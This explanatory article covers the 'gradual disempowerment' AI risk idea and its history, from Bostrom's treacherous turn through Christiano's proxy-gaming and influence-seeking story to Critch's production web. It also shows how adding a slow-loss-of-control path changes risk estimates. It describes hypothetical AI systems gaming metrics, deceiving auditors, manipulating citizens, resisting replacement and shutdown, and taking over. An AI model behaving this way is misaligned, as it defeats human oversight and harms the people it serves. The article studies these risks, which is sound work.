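# Gradual disempowerment: how slow loss of human control became a named AI risk, and what it did to risk estimates

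## Sudden takeover, slow loss of control, and what a risk estimate counts

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could permanently lose influence over its economies, states and cultures by adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea, though others had described versions of it before. For most of its history, the study of catastrophic risk from AI concentrated instead on a very capable system that turns against people and defeats them quickly.

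AI risk researchers often state how likely they think an AI catastrophe is as a single percentage. Once they accept that humans could lose control slowly as well as suddenly, that percentage might rise. It might also stay the same if they shift some of the probability they had given to sudden takeover to slow loss of control.

### The picture of sudden takeover

The best-known statement of the older picture is *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The book drew together arguments that had built up over several decades. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field, summarizes their argument as follows: a sudden jump in AI capability would produce a superintelligence, a system far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, which would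 pursue goals and be able to dominate the rest of the world. Almost any goal it might have would lead to catastrophe, so building it would end in catastrophe unless its designers took great care.

The jump depends on what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. A machine that is better than people at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines, so it can build a better machine, which can then build an even better one. If this happens fast enough, the project that started it gets ahead of all others before they can respond. Its system then has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

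Bostrom argues that such a system would harm people even without malice. In his view, intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a brilliant system might have a trivial goal. He also argues that nearly any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and to keep people from switching it off. His best-known illustration is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Turning the whole Earth into a paperclip factory would serve that goal, as would stopping anyone who tried to interfere.

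Testing would not reliably reveal the danger. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom imagines developers who have watched driverless cars and military robots grow safer as they grew smarter. They test a new general-purpose system in an isolated environment, see it only cooperate, and release it. But a weak system may have reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, and that reason disappears once the system is strong enough. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behavior the treacherous turn. The system need not plan this in advance. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it may give helpful answers and earn money for years, until it becomes capable of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain.

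Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk*, pointed out that much of this argument depends on a sudden jump in capabilities. If capabilities rose gradually, rivals would stay close behind the leading system, which could not easily dominate them. Developers could learn by trial and error, and clumsy attempts at deception would probably be noticed before skillful ones became possible.

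Some readers doubted the jump from the start. In October 2014 an online reading group discussed decisive advantage in a session that Katja Grace (2014) posted as *Superintelligence 7*. One rough estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter thought this too strict, since controlling a well-chosen fraction of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest share of world output. He also thought others would be more likely to confiscate a rich AI firm's assets than to let the firm steal theirs. Unless capability changed rapidly, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

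People also argue about a somewhat simpler picture than the one in Bostrom's book. Burden and colleagues describe the lone, suddenly superintelligent system as the scenario most readers remember, and note that Bostrom included many others. Gradual technical progress also does not rule out a sudden takeover. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy to historical cases that a decisive lead could emerge even when progress is gradual. Sudden takeover therefore means a fast, decisive loss of control to one or more misaligned AI systems that act against humans, whether the technology improved quickly or slowly beforehand.

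### Losing control slowly

A slow loss of control involves no seizure of power. A bank lets an AI system decide on loans because the system makes fewer bad ones, and a ministry hands over its policy analysis for similar reasons. Each decision makes sense to the people making it, and at first they could reverse it. Over the years, people hold fewer of the positions from which they could change course, and institutions depend less on their work and consent. Eventually people can no longer undo the arrangement, even if most of them want to, and there may be no particular day on which they lost control.

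The concept of intent alignment, from technical safety research, helps distinguish slow loss of control from sudden takeover. Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user or owner wants. A system that orders the wrong medicine by mistake is still intent-aligned, because the term concerns aims rather than competence. Sudden takeover requires a failure of intent alignment. In a slow loss of control, the bank's system may do just what the bank wants, and the trouble comes from what all the banks, ministries and other owners are doing together. Some accounts of slow loss do start from misaligned systems, including the one that Christiano (2019) contrasted with the stereotypical fast catastrophe in *What failure looks like*.

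Slow versions of the risk were described before 2019. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) included a category he called whimpers, in which a civilization more advanced than ours evolves slowly and irreversibly until the things people value have all but disappeared. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the blogger Scott Alexander, described automated companies with automated investors that trade with one another until economic activity has no connection to human wants. Alexander expected a superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab" before such an economy could form.

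### What goes into the number

Bostrom (2002) defines an existential catastrophe as one that either wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction counts, and so does a permanent dystopian dictatorship under which billions of people stay alive. A permanent loss of control to AI can therefore count even if it kills nobody.

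Whether a particular slow scenario counts as an existential risk is a matter of judgment, because people who have lost all influence might still be rich and comfortable. Adamczewski noticed that Christiano and Grace, who had both argued for more gradual scenarios, seemed undecided about whether to call them existential risks. Someone who thinks a scenario is not an existential risk has no reason to include it in an estimate of existential risk, however likely it seems.

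A threat model describes a causal path from AI development to catastrophe. Bales compares building one to planning at NASA, where engineers look for failures plausible enough to guard against, without trying to prove that any will happen. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into an account of how people come to build powerful AI and one of how that AI leads to catastrophe. Some threat models also include assumptions about the rest of the world. Bales develops one in which disinformation, unemployment, cyberattacks and other harms make one another worse, and he assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it. Any probability for this path is conditional on those assumptions, so using it in an overall estimate requires first estimating how likely they are.

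These probabilities are credences, meaning a person's degrees of belief stated as numbers. Nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he counts ignition as a real risk given what people knew then.

Total risk is the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe by any path. The figures people give often cover less than that. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, Christiano put the danger from AI alignment at about 10%. He said he was counting only failures of intent alignment, which left out most of what people normally worry about. He also meant a 10% loss in the expected value of the future, not a 10% chance of disaster, and he said he had made the number up.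 His figure therefore can't be compared directly with another researcher's estimate of total risk.

To add separate paths into a total risk, a person needs a partition, meaning a list of possibilities that do not overlap and together cover everything. One method Bostrom describes for judging humanity's prospects is to give each way of failing a probability, add the probabilities, and subtract the sum from one. If one possible future fits under two headings, the sum includes it twice.

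The list also has to be complete, and careful thought cannot guarantee that. Bostrom thought it would be foolish to feel sure that people had already imagined every significant danger, so he included an entry for something unforeseen in each of his four categories of existential risk. A catch-all entry like this, "something else," has a probability but no specific scenario.

### When a new path enters the estimate

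Suppose someone puts a 10% chance on an AI catastrophe, all of it from sudden takeover, with nothing set aside for other paths. She then reads what she finds a convincing argument for slow loss of control and gives that path 5%, defining it so that it doesn't overlap with sudden takeover. Because her probabilities must add up to 100%, she has to take those 5 points from elsewhere. Her total risk rises to 15% if she takes them from the 90% she had placed on no AI catastrophe, but stays at 10% if she takes them from sudden takeover.

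| | Before | Adding | Shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Slow loss of control | not considered | 5% | 5% |
| No AI catastrophe | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| **Total risk** | **10%** | **15%** | **10%** |

Adding makes sense if the argument has persuaded her that some futures she had thought safe are dangerous. Shifting makes sense if she still expects trouble in the same futures as before, but now thinks people would lose control slowly in half of them. She could also do some of both and arrive at, say, 12%. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed rules for revising beliefs when a new possibility comes to mind. One of these, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same.

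Bostrom raised both responses in 2002, in a remark about a bias toward good stories. Films show people fighting off robots far more often than they show humanity abruptly going extinct, so he suspected that people find undramatic scenarios less plausible than they should. He wrote that correcting for this would move probability from exciting risks to dull ones, and possibly also raise the probability of existential risks as a group.

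How alarmed she should be depends on her total estimate. If it rises from 10% to 15%, she has 50% more reason to accept precautions such as slowing AI development, which would delay its benefits. If it stays at 10%, she has no new reason for alarm overall, even though she now fears something that had never occurred to her. People who follow published estimates can easily miss such a change in what someone fears, because the total is the same.

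How a risk estimate is split between takeover and slow loss of control also matters for deciding which work to fund. In the 2019 interview, Christiano used his 10% estimate to put a rough value on one more person's work. If a thorough effort could cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and one more person could achieve a thousandth of that reduction, that person would save one part in 20,000 of the future's expected value, which he considered a good deal. If the risk from takeover is only 5%, and the same effort again halves it, that person saves one part in 40,000. In this example, the value of work against takeover halves if half of the 10% is shifted to the slow path, but stays the same if the slow path's risk is added to the 10%.

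The division of a fixed budget also changes. A funder who split the money in proportion to risk would give the slow path a third of it after adding and half of it after shifting. This rule is crude because it ignores how much good the money can do on each path, but the split matters because the two paths may need different work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the slow path calls for substantially different research and policy. A test that catches an AI system deceiving its developers helps against a treacherous turn, but it does not address the risk from a bank's lending system that deceives no one and does exactly what the bank wants.

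## 2019: Christiano's account of systems that optimize what can be measured

Paul Christiano was working on AI alignment at OpenAI when he posted *What failure looks like* to the forum LessWrong in March 2019. The post tells a two-part story of AI failure that he found more realistic than the stereotype. He thought failure would probably not involve a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity. In Part I, AI systems that pursue measurable targets gradually replace human intentions in steering society. In Part II, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these systems eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Both parts assume that people use AI across the economy and government without having solved intent alignment.

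### Goals that trial and error can reach

Christiano starts with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. A persuader can try many approaches and keep whichever ones work, or build a model of Bob's behavior and search it for actions that lead to the vote. Both methods work because the result is easy to check and arrives soon. If someone instead wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand the problem and have reasons to expect a good outcome.

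Many goals have a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure. Reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than whether someone has a good life, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than actual control over resources. Organizations already favor proxies, and Christiano expected machine learning to increase this tendency by letting them test a huge number of strategies against any target they can measure.

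Some commenters on the post doubted that AI would change much about this problem. Tobias Baumann pointed out that people in organizations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to pursue other goals too. Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or a collapse already under way. Christiano told Baumann that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works, which suits measurable goals. He agreed that AI need not always be like this, and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong.

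The argument in *What failure looks like* also does not depend on competition becoming stronger. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021) treats it as mainly about competitive politics and economics. Christiano replied there that he expected measurable goals to become even easier to pursue relative to other goals, with no change in the strength of competition. Organizations with measurable goals already tend to outcompete the rest, and this change would increase their advantage.

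People now influence where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expected that influence to shrink as reasoning honed by trial and error outperformed human reasoning, until optimization toward measurable goals determined where society goes.

### Reported crime, step by step

Christiano sketched how this might happen in companies, investing, legislatures and the police, but gave few concrete details. In July 2020 Ben Pace published a summary of the post and its long comment thread. Two months later Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, added a real example from policing. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, CompStat made cities much safer at first, but officers also began to underreport and misreport crimes. In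 one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that crime had fallen only about 40%. At those rates, a city that began with 100 crimes, all recorded, would end up with 60 crimes but record only 20. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, and the 40% is only the officers' impression, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Suppose a city gives an AI system control of its policing and rewards it for lowering reported crime. At first the system sends patrols to the streets with the most burglaries, and both actual and reported crime fall. Eventually further prevention gets harder, and it becomes easier to lower the figure by changing what people report. Donald Hobson, who commented on both Clarke's and Christiano's posts, gave the example of a system that makes the crime report form longer so that fewer people fill it in.

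Hobson found this example fairly reassuring, because people would quickly see what the system was doing and stop it, and they would have to patch it many times before it found a trick they couldn't detect. Christiano agreed that such repairs would work for a while, but worried that society would become too complex for people to design the repairs themselves.

In the imaginary city, officials might respond to the form by adding a survey of how safe residents feel. The system then learns what raises the survey score, which may include giving people a false sense of security. Next the officials want audits, but the system makes far too many decisions for people to check, so the officials buy a second AI system to do the auditing. They have to judge that system by something measurable too, such as how many complaints it resolves. In Christiano's account, the police end up hiding their failures,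 suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens, while the reported figures keep improving.

Each repair can look sensible at the time. In a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano imagined someone who scores an AI system every week and discovers that it earned a good score by fooling them. They can start judging it on how its work looks a month later, which fixes every problem they have seen. Any problem that remains takes longer to show up than anything they have observed. A system trained on these corrections might learn to stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat only in ways that nobody can ever discover or punish.

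How far the deception goes depends on the kind of system the city has bought. Clarke considers a narrow system that only tries to minimize complaints before the end of the day. A long advertising campaign to convince people that complaining is useless would not help with that goal, but the system might offer better protection to those who don't complain. A more general system with longer-term goals could do much more, including dividing its opponents or cutting funds for research on alternatives.

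### Why people might not turn back

Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a while. Many would have a vague sense that something was off, and populist movements might push for reform without knowing what to change. A state that restrained its AI systems would fall behind economically and militarily.

Clarke asked whether this would be permanent. In Part I, AI systems do not directly cause human extinction, so it is an existential risk in its own right only if humanity gets stuck in a worse world than it could have had. Clarke gave five reasons why it might, which the police example can illustrate. A police chief who gives up the software will see reported crime rise and may lose the job. The companies that profit from the software will lobby against restrictions. Citizens will disagree about whether there is a problem,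 since all the clear evidence comes from figures that look good. After some years, no human officers will remember how to do the work, and the city won't be able to function without the system. Finally, the system may resist replacement, because switching it off would make its figures worse.

Clarke relied on the last two, dependence and resistance, to explain how a long delay could become permanent. Rohin Shah also found these two the most convincing.

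Clarke also looked for historical precedents, one of which was New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had a great deal of influence over its future. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty they knew would bring more settlers. The British later broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. The case is a good example of people losing control through steps that each made sense. But the British had aims of their own from the beginning, so they resemble the influence-seeking systems of Part II more than software that lowers a crime figure.

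The spread of farming is closer to Part I in this respect. Clarke cites evidence that it made people less healthy for thousands of years. Communities still adopted it, because farmers outnumbered and displaced hunter-gatherers, and after some generations farming communities had too many people and too few hunting skills to go back. Clarke calls the precedents "far from decisive", and they don't provide a rate for calculating a probability for AI.

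How bad the result would be is also unclear. Clarke lists four possibilities:

- Humans slowly go extinct, much as insects do today.
- Disease and aging are gone, but people have no real freedom and spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds.
- Life is better than it is now, but human values are only one force among many, and people can use just 1% of the resources in space that they might have had.
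- People correct the proxies along the way and live fairly good lives, though they still miss out on some of those resources.

Clarke thought Christiano had the third in mind but could not see why it should be the most likely. Whether it would count as an existential catastrophe is a matter of judgment, as with other slow scenarios.

In a footnote, Clarke worried that Part I could happen even if researchers solved intent alignment. Christiano had presented Part I as a result of failing to solve that problem. He argued with the AI researcher Andrew Critch over a similar question in 2021.

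### Systems that seek influence

Part II begins with organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, which all tend to expand their influence and can come to dominate the system they are part of unless something holds them back. Christiano expected machine learning to produce more things like this, because training tries out enormous numbers of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.

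Suppose training for the police system produces two candidates. One is trying to prevent crime. The other is trying to control as much of the city as it can, and it understands that the city will keep using only a system that scores well. Both do what the trainers reward, so they get the same score. Stricter tests for good behavior don't necessarily help, because they also reward the second candidate for appearing good. People could build automated defenses to detect such systems, but they would have to train those too, and that training could also select for influence-seeking.

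Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would give a system reason to do so, whereas the goal its designers intended is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behavior before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

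At first these systems would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Now and then one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take the money and run, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. If people were good at catching small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one that showed how serious the problem was.

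As people came to depend on more of these systems, they would eventually be unable to recover if many failed at once. From then on, an influence-seeking system might gain more from a catastrophe than from continued cooperation. Christiano thought the catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, the disruption would push others into conditions unlike those they were trained in, and the failures would spread. Afterwards, people would still face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of. People could also lose control quietly, for example if generals gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

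Richard Ngo questioned this step in the comments, arguing that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reasons to police one another. He noted that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Dai added that AI systems might act because they expected people to take influence back from them. Ngo thought coordination would be hard for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

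Ngo reread the post in 2020 and found that it did not specify whether AI systems would need to control armies, or how well they would have to cooperate. He lowered his credence in the scenario. In 2019, Jan Kulveit, later the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, had given reasons for "careful optimism" about both parts of the post. Human values might turn out to be a complex combination of measurable goals, so proxies could capture them. Influence-seeking might also take more computation than straightforward behavior, so developers could partly suppress it by rewarding systems that compute less.

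### How the slow story becomes a fast one

Christiano wrote that there is no clear line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. When the police system hides complaints, it may be lowering the figure in the way its training rewarded, or it may be protecting its own position. Officials would see the same behavior in both cases and might learn the difference only when they tried to replace the system.

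The two parts can also happen one after the other. Influence-seeking systems can spread through the world of Part I while people argue about whether anything is wrong, and then turn its slow decline into a rapid collapse. Daniel Kokotajlo matched the second half of this story point by point to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and Zack Davis called it a treacherous turn that happens piecemeal across society instead of in a single system. This second half meets the definition of sudden takeover, even though years of slow decline may have helped make it possible.

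Carl Shulman thought Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize the world. He cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, who had taken the first scenario to mean human irrelevance. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of Part II but disagreed about Part I. He thought developers could probably train systems to produce outcomes that people would find acceptable on video, and that such systems would not go around killing anyone. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. Shulman reminded him that Christiano himself had written elsewhere about AI systems that tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that he expected people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the most likely failures were near misses in which people had at least prevented the obvious disasters.

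Christiano conceded that Part I was "misleading" about timing. He expected a robot takeover to follow soon after its events, perhaps within about a year, because AI would be speeding everything up by then. Part I described the last period in which people could still have changed the outcome, and that period might seem very short to an onlooker. Shulman doubted that even a short middle period would be stable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the remaining problems, while people who had lost the power to fix them would go on to lose nearly everything.

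This makes it hard to classify *What failure looks like* as an account of either slow or sudden loss of control. Someone who puts 5% on Part I and another 5% on takeover may be counting many of the same futures twice, since Christiano expected one to lead to the other. His later remarks linked the two more closely. He told Filan in 2021 that if people failed, he pictured the world gradually going off the rails, with people like a rich man who gives instructions to his subordinates and can never find out why nothing happens. He also said that systems that pursue good scores and systems that pursue arbitrary goals of their own both lead to "basically the same place". In a clarification that the commenter Mau later quoted under the original post, he described catastrophic versions of Part I as a subset of misaligned power-seeking, which he thought was the main way the problem would become permanent.

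### Replacing the stereotype or adding to it

Wei Dai doubted that any single story could cover most of the risk. In the top-rated comment on the post, Dai listed five other scenarios:

- AI-powered propaganda makes everyone effectively insane.
- Groups of people settle space with the help of AI, and each builds a terrible utopia.
- A country lets one AI run its whole economy, and that AI eventually turns on humanity.
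- AI systems lock in a flawed version of human values so that they can merge with one another more easily.
- The stereotype comes true after all, because a lot of spare computing power is available when researchers make the last breakthrough.

Christiano replied that the single-AI economy and the stereotype would make the risks he had described worse without changing their broad outline. He classed the other three as separate problems because they did not come from a failure of intent alignment, so his post covers only part of the total risk. Dai still worried that readers would remember a vivid story and fear only what it described.

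The post gives no numerical probabilities, but Christiano wrote that failure would "probably" not match the stereotype, which implies that he gave the stereotype less than half of the probability of failure. He did not say that failure was more likely than people had thought, and he noted that none of his concerns were new. On this reading, someone who had expected only the stereotype would move most of that probability to Christiano's story and keep the same total.

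The split also depends on how fast AI improves. With a fast enough takeoff, Christiano expected something closer to the stereotype, because the same problems would occur inside one AI lab before society had widely adopted the technology. Someone who came to expect slower progress would therefore assign more probability to his story, even if their view of the alignment problem had not changed.

The post gave some readers a reason to raise their estimate of total risk. Christiano told Dai that he had described a future close to business as usual so that people could separate objections to there being any risk from objections to things that make it worse, such as a fast takeoff. Suppose a reader thinks a fast takeoff has a 20% chance of happening and would end in catastrophe half the time. If she considers gradual progress completely safe, her total is 10%. If the post then persuades her that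 gradual progress has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, her total rises by 4 points (5% of the remaining 80%) to 14%. Christiano already expected that gradual progress could end in catastrophe, so he didn't have the same reason to raise his estimate.

Christiano's published figures do not show how much of the risk comes from measurable proxies and how much from influence-seeking systems. In the 2021 interview he told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, somewhat higher than the 10% he had given in 2019. This estimate already includes the chance that people succeed; if they failed as badly as possible, he expected to lose close to 100% of the future's value. He first gave separate probabilities for different outcomes in 2023.

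## 2020 and 2021: competition among many systems as the cause

In both parts of *What failure looks like*, people lose control because they rely on AI systems whose aims differ from their own. Some researchers thought competition among AI systems could have the same result even if every system did what its owner wanted. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, developed this idea into a detailed threat model in 2020 and 2021. Christiano replied that competition would have this result only if the systems were misaligned. If he was right, the threat model gives people who already worry about misalignment little reason to raise their estimates of total risk.

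### Harm without malice or accident

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published a month before Christiano's post, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) questioned the usual division of AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They wanted people to look further back, at the incentives and pressures that led to that step. They called this a structural perspective, and structural risk is the risk of harm that comes from the situation people are in.

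One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking schedules forced a country to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent view, this helped turn a series of mostly defensive decisions into a huge war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if they did contribute, they did so without malfunctioning or being misused.

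Another example is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

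Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking what would happen if one person or organization behaved differently. If a terrorist changes his mind, that attack doesn't happen. When a risk is structural, it stays about the same, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressure. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. To reduce the risk, many actors have to change together. Laws can achieve this within a country, but no authority can impose it on rival states.

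Structural risk is hard to list separately from other risks. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident that also had structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) points out that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Someone who gave separate probabilities to accidents and structural risks would have to assign the crash to one category or count it twice.

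### An economy that doesn't need people

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, applied this kind of thinking to human extinction. They introduced the term "prepotent" for AI technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that people could not stop even if they all agreed to. Such technology need not be superintelligent, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the animal's immune system can respond.

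They argued that prepotent technology would, by default, probably kill everyone. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, whereas machines can work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore make it unlivable for people. Careful design might prevent this, but only if someone were in a position to do it.

Critch and Krueger noted that most technical safety research had studied one person, or one well-organized institution, delegating to one AI system. They did not expect such an arrangement to last. Once a powerful system worked, outsiders would want a share of control, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could sell copies, and rival groups would try to build their own. Many people would soon be delegating to many systems, which could interact in ways nobody had planned.

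Critch and Krueger gave evidence for both optimism and pessimism about how people would handle this. Countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But competing traders' algorithms set off a sudden stock market crash on May 6, 2010. They did not say which precedent was the better guide.

One of their scenarios resembles the later production web. Companies that run without human workers or managers spread through finance and manufacturing, and later through mining, oil and forestry. Eventually they can supply one another with everything they need and keep growing. People then have nothing the companies want and can no longer influence them through trade. The machine economy as a whole has become prepotent, though no single person or company decided to create it. Its pollution or resource use would probably kill people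 unless the companies coordinated to protect them for non-economic reasons.

This scenario is close to Scott Alexander's ascended economy, with a more explicit account of how people die. Critch and Krueger left out futures in which people survive but live badly, partly to avoid arguing about which of those count. They gave no probability for it and wrote that they were not trying to show that extinction was likely.

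In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, posted in November 2020, Critch controversially gave a score of 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to preference learning, which tries to teach AI systems what people want. He rated computational social choice, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, far higher, though he called his scores entirely subjective. He explained in the comments that powerful systems serving only their own users might cause more political conflict and competition. He assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

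### A process that continues whoever takes part

In March 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which gave concrete stories of extinction for a problem he had previously described only in general terms. A multipolar world has several powerful actors instead of one dominant one. A RAAP is a process among several agents that tends to play out the same way no matter which of them carry out its steps.

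His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the distracted person catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because the people at the front choose the route, but who is at the front can change. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading just one member not to go to the restaurant.

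Critch thought that shutting down or aligning one company's AI might do little to stop some dangerous processes if another company would then take its place, and that changing the rules for all companies might be easier. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats the robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) as essentially the same idea as a structural cause. Critch also asked what keeps such a process going and how it could continue after people interfered with one part of it.

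### The production web

In the first version of the story, 1a, technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It soon does most of the managers' work, and in some companies it replaces the chief executive. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so more of them automate. The most automated companies negotiate faster and increasingly trade with one another. One of these companies adapts the software to do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

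By then the companies form a web that can operate without outside suppliers. Each one roughly tries to produce as much as it can in its industry, but its real objectives are encoded in networks of parameters that nobody can read. People get plenty of cheap goods, so it's hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only keeping it content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

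Critch then changed who does what:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work automated first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Banks | Companies switch to digital currencies and bypass them | Same as 1a | Some automate and keep handling the companies' money |
| Governments | Lose track of the companies without ordinary payment records | Same as 1a | Demand detailed reports, but strict countries loosen their rules or fall behind |
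| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

All three versions involve competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course much as a thermostat corrects changes in temperature. A company that keeps human managers takes longer to make deals and loses business until it automates or shrinks. In version 1c, countries come under similar pressure because those with looser rules attract companies and boom. Anyone who understands the loop can predict that machines will take people's jobs, even without knowing which jobs will go first.

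Critch wrote the three versions to end in the same way, so they illustrate the idea but don't show that it is true. One reviewer of Critch's post praised it highly but thought it assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports a weaker claim, that companies that invest heavily in reducing risks may be at a disadvantage to those that put speed first. That disadvantage might delay a safety test or weaken a standard without removing people from the economy.

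Critch did not think competition had to end this way. He suggested setting up more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another and reducing the pressure to a tolerable level, though he said nobody had yet worked out what that level was. Some RAAPs are also useful. Some organizations that researchers have studied operate dangerous technology safely for decades, partly because their procedures keep working whoever is on duty.

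### The same story in two years

Critch also wrote stories in which the catastrophe happens quickly. In one, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and threaten massive retaliation against any attack. One country's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. The story depends on each country protecting itself by threatening the other, and the result is the same whether the system launches the weapons itself or misinforms people who have orders to launch them.

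Version 1d of the production web, which Critch calls a flash economy, begins with a company that releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use it to build automated organizations that arrange deals and take a share of the profits in a digital currency. Dozens of these organizations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly because some run anonymous news sites that leak true information at useful moments.

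One of these organizations starts building free solar-powered homes, and by the end of the first year it is completing 100,000 a day. Most people are delighted. Early in the second year, the leaders of the nuclear powers agree to give up their weapons, some of them after armed drones arrive. Three of the organizations then begin covering the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day until it runs out of resources. If none shut down, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

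Critch asked readers not to focus on how fast the technology develops, because the same kind of process can run at any speed. A RAAP is a kind of cause, whereas gradual disempowerment describes how people lose control. Competition also drives version 1d, but in that version machines act against humans by threatening heads of state with drones, and people lose control within about a year. Version 1d therefore fits the definition of sudden takeover better than that of gradual disempowerment.

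### Why would an aligned company abandon its shareholders?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented that the systems in Critch's stories seemed misaligned in the ordinary sense, since they did not serve their users or owners. Christiano agreed and asked why a company would try to maximize production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders.

In his view, competition explains why companies produce and invest a lot, but not why people never benefit from the proceeds. An aligned company could automate everything, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals while still spending its wealth as its shareholders wished. If drinking water ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure water as it did to build factories. It would also warn the board about where things were heading. The story doesn't explain when or why any of this would stop.

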